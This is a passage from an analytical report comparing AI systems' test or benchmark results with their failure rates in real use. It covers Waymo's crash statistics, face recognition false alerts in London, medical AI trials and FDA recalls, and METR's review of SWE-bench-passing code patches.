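The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, took the second approach. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but usually not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 percent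 of 736 crashes met this standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the study's rate for human drivers as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

The screening greatly affects the comparison with human drivers. If it also kept 22 percent of Waymo's driverless crashes, the 64 counted came from roughly 290 reported ones. Counting all of those would give 5.8 crashes per million miles, and the same cars would appear to crash about 40 percent more often than people. Teoh and colleagues had good reasons to screen, but the result depends on a judgment about each crash, and they consider reading every account unsustainable as fleets grow.

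The study also found that Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had 50 crashes serious enough to count, and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10. It gives no crash rate for either company because neither published its driverless mileage.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own figures cover a much longer distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo puts its rate at 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had a little over 1,000. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95 percent, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

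Waymo uses "benchmark" to mean a baseline, the crash rate of people driving in the same places. The 82 percent is therefore the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers, and does not measure whether the cars do better or worse on the road than in testing.

The method comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

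1. Take Waymo's injury crashes from its reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. Leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and those in which it was legally parked, because police data wouldn't count the car in either case.
2. Take police-reported injury crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and divide the number of vehicles involved by the miles that people drove there.
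3. Reweight the human rate so that each part of a city counts in proportion to the miles Waymo drives in it.
4. Raise the human rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, according to an NHTSA estimate, people never report to the police.

The third step applies the reweighting that Gans recommends to buyers of AI systems, but by neighbourhood instead of task type. This is possible here because both crashes and miles are recorded by location.

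Waymo reports a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rates differ. In San Francisco, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 percent below the human rate of 6.71. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is fairly similar, at 0.86, but the human rate is only 2.49, so the reduction is 65 percent.

### Objections to the comparison

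The human injury crash rate includes a correction for unreported crashes, based on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, the human rate before correction was about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74 percent below that. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use this correction.

Robotaxis also spend part of their time empty, when there are no occupants to injure. The IIHS researchers acknowledged this limitation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not there are passengers. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent than for human drivers. Waymo's reply seems good, because empty cars may explain part of the reduction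 in injuries but can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

A more awkward objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, in cars of all ages. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, and the average is the right comparison for that. But someone choosing between taking a robotaxi and driving home sober in a new car needs a comparison with sober drivers in new cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that addresses the age of the car. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars doesn't explain much of the difference. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

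The results also apply only to the roads in the data. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison does not adjust for time of day because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages. The cities where Waymo operates get no appreciable snow.

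Although Waymo is assessing its own product, outsiders can check its analysis, because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations. IIHS, using a different method and an earlier period, also found fewer injury crashes, with a reduction of 81 percent. The two analyses differ more on individual cities. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a rate 4 percent above the human one in Austin, where it had little data. Part of the difference from Waymo's figures must come from including crashes without injuries, and part may come from Waymo's reweighting of its baseline by neighbourhood.

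The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets looks strong, but it is a weaker measure of how often the driving system fails. Crash counts include crashes that are probably not the Waymo's failure, such as when a distracted driver runs into one waiting at a red light, and miss failures that cause no crash, such as when a Waymo runs a red light at an empty junction. About half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 in all, were front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Better software could probably do little to prevent many of the remaining crashes.

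Waymo also pools data from every software version it has used, so the 0.67 figure doesn't describe any single version. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, which is true for now. If two versions each drove 10 million miles and had 7 and 14 injury crashes, the difference could well be chance.

### How well the news record matches the official one

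*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AI Incident Database (AIID) against California's mandatory reports on self-driving vehicles, which are more complete. AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, is a co-author of the paper, which found that the database largely failed this test.

Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents, with 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. There was no incident in 57 percent of those months. Reports appeared on average 170 days after the event, though a few very late ones raise the average. The curve they fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days.

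They then compared the monthly counts with collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from January 2019 onwards. AIID never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match, so AIID counts account for under 2 percent of the variation in official collisions. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which is still too low to rule out chance.

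Abraham and colleagues also looked for points at which each series changed level. They found five in the official series and three in AIID, two of which coincided. AIID's clearest failure concerns Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell to almost zero, but AIID incidents in the following six months were somewhat above their earlier level because the press was writing about the accident. The increase is small enough to be noise, but the AIID count did not show that Cruise had stopped operating.

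They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the AIID series and once using the DMV series. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The test was stricter than necessary because one phase is for months without incidents. That phase covered 54 percent of the AIID months in the comparison and none of the DMV months, so agreement was impossible in more than half the months. In the remaining months, the classifications agreed about one-third of the time.

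A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two series cover different events. The AIID series includes Tesla driver-assistance cases and events outside California, while the DMV series contains only collisions that companies reported under the state's self-driving rules. The series would therefore differ even if news coverage were perfect. The low correlation reflects this difference in scope as well as incomplete reporting, and these effects can't be separated using the published results.

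The same mismatch affects their incident rate. They divide 39 AIID incidents, some from outside California, by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. They call the result, 1.67 per million miles, comparable to a national human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, with caveats about the data. This also compares a rate per vehicle with what appears to be a rate per crash, the mistake that Waymo's two-car example illustrates. They find a falling trend in incidents per mile, but it isn't statistically significant.

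A better test would start from the individual DMV reports and look for each one in AIID. The share found would directly estimate the reporting probability, and it could be broken down by severity. It would probably be high for deaths and close to zero for dented bumpers.

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can still learn something useful from AIID. By reading the entries, they identified Waymo's early testing in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its suspension in 2023 as the moments when the risk in California changed. Their claim is plausible, but they didn't convene a panel of experts, and they already knew what had happened. A fair test would give the entries to people who hadn't seen the official series and ask them to date the changes.

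### The missing test result

Driverless cars have data on failures in real use, or at least a good crash rate. The matching benchmark result would be a prediction, made before a software version goes on the road, of how often it will crash there.

The closest thing to a benchmark result in Waymo's published material is a simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent. That figure matches the reduction in injury crashes on the road only by coincidence, since the simulation covers fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate road rate for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles.

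Such a simulation also can't predict the total crash rate on its own. It starts from crashes that people had, so it can show how many of those the software would avoid, but not how many new ones the software would cause, for instance by stopping where no human driver would.

Waymo tests each new version before release against its own criteria. Some of these tests compare the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger. On the road, Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, so the two sets of results would have different baselines even if it published both. To make predicted and actual results comparable, Waymo could test a version in simulated traffic that matches where the cars will drive, publish the expected number of injury crashes per million miles, and then report the actual number for that version.

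No common test exists that would let outsiders measure this gap for several companies. An entry in the US government's list of planned regulations, published by the Office of Management and Budget, says there is "no uniform approach" to assessing the safety of automated vehicles. NHTSA plans to define a set of driving skills and repeatable tests for them, and scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. The plan includes measures to predict safety outcomes for each skill and to track them afterwards. If NHTSA keeps both parts, its design will come very close to pairing test results with real-world outcomes.

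California's road-testing requirement covers too few miles to show whether a car has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Under the 2026 rules, the state's DMV requires 50,000 test miles at each stage from makers of light vehicles, plus a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses, a car would average 0.19 such crashes in 50,000 miles, so most cars that drove no better than people would still finish a stage without one.

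### Face recognition: 520 false alerts predicted, 10 recorded

Live face recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers when a score exceeds a threshold. It can flag someone who isn't on the list (a false alert) or fail to flag someone who is (a missed match).

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published its tests of the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses in the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. At a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on a test watchlist who walked past the cameras. It gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and for about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000. The rate rises with the length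 of the list because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it.

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025 gives about 3.1 million faces scanned and 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Multiplying the number of scans by NPL's rates gives the following:

| Basis | False alerts in 3.1 million scans |
|---|---|
| NPL rate, 10,000 people on the watchlist | About 520 |
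| NPL rate, 1,000 people on the watchlist | About 52 |
| Recorded by the police | 10 |

The Met's watchlists are closer to the larger size, so the test rate predicts about 50 times as many false alerts as there actually were. At that rate, about one alert in five would have been false, but the actual share was one in 200.

The threshold is the most likely reason. The Met has said it runs the system at 0.64, a stricter setting than 0.6, and NPL saw no false alerts at 0.64. The 520 is therefore a prediction for a setting the police weren't using, and can't be compared directly with the recorded rate. NPL's result at 0.64 can't provide the missing prediction either, because the recorded rate is about 1 in 310,000, and a test would need close to a million scans without a false alert to show that the rate was no higher than that. The definition of exposure may also differ, if the police system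 counts the same person more than once as they cross the camera's view.

The system produced far fewer false alerts in the field than in testing, although people usually expect field results to be worse. It may not have been more accurate, because a stricter threshold also reduces false alerts while increasing missed matches. A high enough threshold would eliminate false alerts by preventing all alerts. Telling whether the system improved or only traded one kind of error for the other requires both error rates at the same setting.

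The police can count false alerts because each alert goes to an officer, who can look at the person and check their identity. Some doubtful cases will remain, such as people who disappear into the crowd before anyone speaks to them. The police can't count missed matches this way. If the system fails to recognise a wanted man, his scan looks like everyone else's in a log of 3.1 million. NPL could count missed matches only because it knew which passers-by were on the list.

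Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Determining whether the system is more likely to flag Black people by mistake requires knowing how many of the 3.1 million faces were Black people's, which the overall total doesn't show. London's population figures are a poor substitute because the number would depend on where the police put the cameras.

The police could estimate missed matches without knowing who is in the crowd. They could put some of their own officers on the watchlist, have them walk past the cameras during ordinary deployments, and count how many the system fails to recognise.

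## Medical AI: test scores, trials with users and recall records

Medical researchers can also test AI with cases whose answers they already know. A team led by the University of Oxford gave such cases to members of the public to find out whether a chatbot that handles a case well on its own still does so when a person describes the case to it. Evidence from real care includes US recalls of AI-enabled medical devices and reviews of the advice that AI assistants gave in clinics.

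### The same model and the same cases, with a user added

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios. The scenarios described people with conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

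Participants had to choose a course of action and name the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers then gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

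| | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

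The middle column of the table splits the loss into two steps. First, in about three conversations in ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, often because it didn't have the facts. In the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues read, 16 users left necessary information out of their first message, and only 7 of them mentioned further symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Then participants left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

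How much of this is a failure of the system depends on what counts as part of the system. If only the model's replies count, the failure rate for identifying conditions rises from about 5 percent when the model is tested alone to about 31 percent when it is tested with a user. The rate rises to at least 65 percent if the user's conclusions also count. The higher figure is probably the one that matters for a product meant to help the public decide what to do.

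The scoring may exaggerate the drop, though. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because models and people both had to pick one of five options. On that measure, the gap is about 12 percentage points instead of 60, and for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance.

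### Whether exams and simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have found the problem with cheaper tests. They picked 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' performance. In several cases a model answered over 80 percent of the questions on a condition correctly, while under 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

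Simulated patients came closer to real users' results on average but still did better than real users. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57 percent of them and named a relevant condition in 61 percent. Its results also varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, its ten attempts at choosing an action were either all correct or all wrong. Simulated scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard when choosing an action, and they didn't predict this at all for naming conditions.

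With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough. For Command R+, in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at identifying conditions, real users scored 0.1 points lower on average, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Three models are also too few to show whether exam scores at least rank models in the right order. People most often want to infer from a high exam score that a model will do well with users, and the study does show that the score doesn't guarantee this.

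### Why this is still a trial

The models and scenarios stayed the same, so the drop comes from having a person use the model. Records of real use can't isolate this cause of the gap, because users, cases and software all change at once.

The participants weren't ill; they received £2.25 to imagine symptoms that a doctor had written out for them. Real patients know their own symptoms better than a participant knows a written scenario, but they may be frightened or in pain, so the failure rate in real use could be lower or higher. Participants in the chatbot groups had to use the chatbot, whereas people at home choose when to ask. The ten scenarios came up about equally often, while real users presumably ask about colds far more often than brain haemorrhages. The 65 percent is therefore the failure rate on a more realistic test, and the failure rate in real use remains unknown.

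The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether people using them would also do better.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5, interview 100 patients by text before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE led the conversation, asking about whatever was missing from the patient's account. Eight weeks after each appointment, doctors determined the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 56 percent of 98 cases, and its list of up to seven suggestions included it in 90 percent.

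In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE had done about as well as primary-care doctors or better. The clinic results aren't directly comparable with those tests, because Brodeur and colleagues adapted the system for the clinic and then changed its underlying model after 50 patients to reduce delays. They also excluded patients who had mental health complaints, were known to be pregnant or had only a phone to type on. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgment of a doctor who had access to AMIE's list of possible diagnoses beforehand. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these 52 cases than in the others.

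A doctor watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. That result is compatible with a true rate of safety stops of up to about 3 percent. The patients also didn't have to reach a conclusion on their own, so the study doesn't include the step at which Bean and colleagues' participants lost half of the good suggestions.

### Joining approvals to recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives each medical device it authorises an identifier. Researchers can use it to link the FDA's summary of the evidence for a device to any entries in its recall database, and then check whether devices with weaker evidence are recalled more often. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, tracked 903 AI-enabled devices by identifier and found that 43 had been recalled. Adverse-event reports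 are harder to link to devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched them to the same 903 devices by maker and product name, a method that can miss reports or include ones about similar products.

The best-known study of this kind, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025), checked 950 devices against recall entries in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same FDA route.

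That route, called 510(k), doesn't require a prospective test on people. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a maker only has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53 percent of the devices and had 92 percent of the recalls.

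Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. They didn't adjust for how many people used a device, and people are more likely to notice a fault in a widely used device. This could explain part of the difference between public and private companies, and so could larger compliance departments that announce recalls faster. "No reported validation" may also mean that a company did a study but the public summary left it out.

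Hardware is another confounder. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1 percent of devices combining software with equipment had been recalled, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software. Some of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' study were for physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6 percent of devices with one. Most of this threefold difference disappears once they adjust for hardware and other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, their model estimates a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. But this adjustment may go too far, because the model also controls for problems that users and makers had reported.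 If poor testing leads to problems that then lead to recalls, controlling for those problems hides part of the effect of testing. It is therefore still unclear how much clinical testing would reduce recalls.

### What the device records lack

Neither study's recall data are enough to calculate a field failure rate. A recall is a decision to correct or withdraw a product, and one recall may follow a single wrong reading or thousands. The recalls for diagnostic and measurement errors covered 935,063 units, but nobody published how often people had used them, so the denominator is missing here too.

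The records are also kept by device rather than by software version. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so if a company corrects a faulty algorithm in a routine update, the fault doesn't appear in the data. There is also no common performance score to compare with the recalls. One maker may report how many strokes its software detects, another may report how accurately its software measures a heart chamber, and many report no clinical result. Both papers therefore had to sort devices by whether a study of the device existed, rather than by how well the device did in it.

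Reporting is also incomplete. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's adverse-event database and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Either nobody filed a report or the search by name missed it. The number of recalled devices is uncertain too. One count found 43 among 903 devices. About three months after that count's cutoff, Lee and colleagues found 60 among 950, and the later date probably doesn't account for the whole difference. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers.

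### Knowing the exposure is not enough

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant that runs inside the patient records of an academic medical centre. The study covered 74,729 logged interactions between September 2025 and April 2026. Staff could click thumbs up or thumbs down after each reply, and did so 1,196 times, or for 1.6 percent of the interactions.

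In the later months, about 39 percent of the rated replies that Unell and colleagues analysed got a thumbs down. The rejection rate across all replies could be anywhere from about 0.6 percent, if staff were happy with every reply they didn't rate, to 39 percent, if they disliked unrated replies just as often. The feedback isn't enough to narrow this range, because the people who give it aren't typical users. Residents used the assistant often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more readily. A thumbs down may also mean that a correct answer was too long. To measure the error rate, someone has to choose which replies to review without waiting for users to complain.

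### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that sends a patient's notes to a language model and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get comments and could ignore them.

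*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases soon after the launch, scoring each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case lacked enough information to judge. Of the other 99 replies, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and none was unsafe.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated the same version between July and September 2024. Clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, and a panel of trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records. They found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent of replies. For example, the model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in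 115 replies (7.8 percent, confidence interval 6.5 to 9.3 percent). These most often recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis.

If 7.8 percent of replies were harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two results, and the most likely reason is how the replies were graded. Penda's team gave each reply a single overall score, so a reply with five good suggestions and one bad one could still earn a 4. Agweyu and colleagues' panel had to judge separately whether a reply contained anything harmful. The panel rated only 37 replies, or 2.5 percent, as major safety concerns. At that rate, an audit of 99 replies would find none about 8 percent of the time, so the difference between the two results may come mainly from minor concerns.

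Results depend on which question reviewers answer, even when the reviewers and replies are the same. The panel judged that all but 14 replies, or 99 percent, followed local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful replies must have been judged to follow them. A benchmark that graded only agreement with guidelines would have reported a failure rate of 1 percent.

Agweyu and colleagues also followed the failures further than most studies do. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and ignored it in the other 48. The researchers followed up and found no patients harmed as a result. That is reassuring, but 67 adopted recommendations is a small enough sample that the true chance of harm could still be around 4 percent for each one.

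### The second version, and the test that nobody ran

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of the tool that runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without it over almost 40,000 visits. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reductions were larger, at 19 and 22 percent. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

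These are errors in the clinicians' final decisions, as far as they can be identified from the notes. They show whether the tool helps but don't measure how often the tool itself is wrong.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and called their patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with AI and 2.0 percent in the group without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the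 AI group and 401 to the other.

Treatment can fail even when the advice was good, so this isn't the tool's failure rate either. The trial has one that comes closer, because an expert panel graded 1,000 of its red alerts:

| Measurement | Version | Replies graded | Unsafe or potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit | 1 | 99 | 0% |
| Physicians' review | 1 | 1,469 | 7.8% (2.5% major) |
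| Trial panel, red alerts only | 2 | 1,000 | 4.2% |

The fall from 7.8 to 4.2 percent doesn't show that the second version is safer, because the two panels answered different questions about different kinds of output. The earlier panel reviewed long replies on every aspect of a case, while the later one reviewed red alerts, which are short warnings about serious problems.

The data from Penda's clinics include the number of uses, a sample of graded replies and, for the trial, an exact record of the model release and its settings. They don't include a benchmark result for the same system. Penda's audit doesn't count as one, since it used live cases after launch. Several of the same researchers built a suitable benchmark, described in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026). It has 507 Kenyan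 cases, and physicians grade safety among other things, but the researchers tested five other models and not GPT-4o, which the clinics used. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, but on questions from community health workers in Rwanda and without Penda's instructions to the model.

The missing half of the pair would take fairly little work to produce. The researchers could run AI Consult, with the trial's model release and settings, on the 507 Kenyan cases and ask the trial's panel the same safety question about the replies. The panel would also need to grade a random sample of everything the tool wrote in the trial, not just the red alerts. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to publish the clinicians' notes and the tool's replies, with patients' identities removed, within a year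 of the trial's publication, so an outside team could do much of this too.

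## Coding agents: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Researchers can grade the same AI-written code change in two ways, by running automated tests and by asking the software's maintainers whether they would accept it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in March 2026 and found that maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Other researchers have tracked AI-written code after developers accepted it, which comes closer to measuring failure in real use.

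### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that someone has already fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must pass a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

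OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that reject correct patches. The leading models OpenAI checked had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

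### What the maintainers decided

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems come from these three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, although they may have recognised some of the human ones.

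The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so their decisions are noisy or their standards have changed. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with an acceptance rate of 34 percent would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

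The adjustment is less precise than the standard error suggests, because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. That rate comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. The gap would then be between about 15 and 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that made little difference, but with so few problems checked, the true share of problems whose tests reject valid patches could be as high as 19 percent. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, have serious flaws. So the real gap may be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

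The gap looks bigger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% chance of passing the automated tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but it has the same chance of being accepted by maintainers only on a task that takes about 8 minutes. These estimates are uncertain because most SWE-bench problems take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate.

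### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

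If a maintainer rejects a patch that passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug, the benchmark has missed a failure it is supposed to detect. Rejecting a working patch because it is badly written doesn't show a fault in the benchmark, since the maintainer is applying a standard that the tests don't cover.

The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures, and many of its patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

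METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. Adjusted scores were still roughly half the benchmark scores, so maintainers' strictness about minor details doesn't seem to explain the gap.

### One attempt, without feedback

The two rates in METR's study come from the same tasks, models and patches but different graders, so the study isolates one cause of the gap between testing and use. It doesn't give a failure rate in real use, since nobody deployed the agents or merged their patches.

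The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been through review. In a real project, a reviewer who dislikes the style of a patch asks for changes, and the author usually makes them. METR says better prompting and elicitation (working harder to get good work out of a model) could probably resolve many of the remaining problems. It explicitly doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code.

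Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents, but they couldn't run the project's normal automated checks, which made the review harder. The problems were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, so the results may not carry over to larger changes.

### Whether the gap is growing

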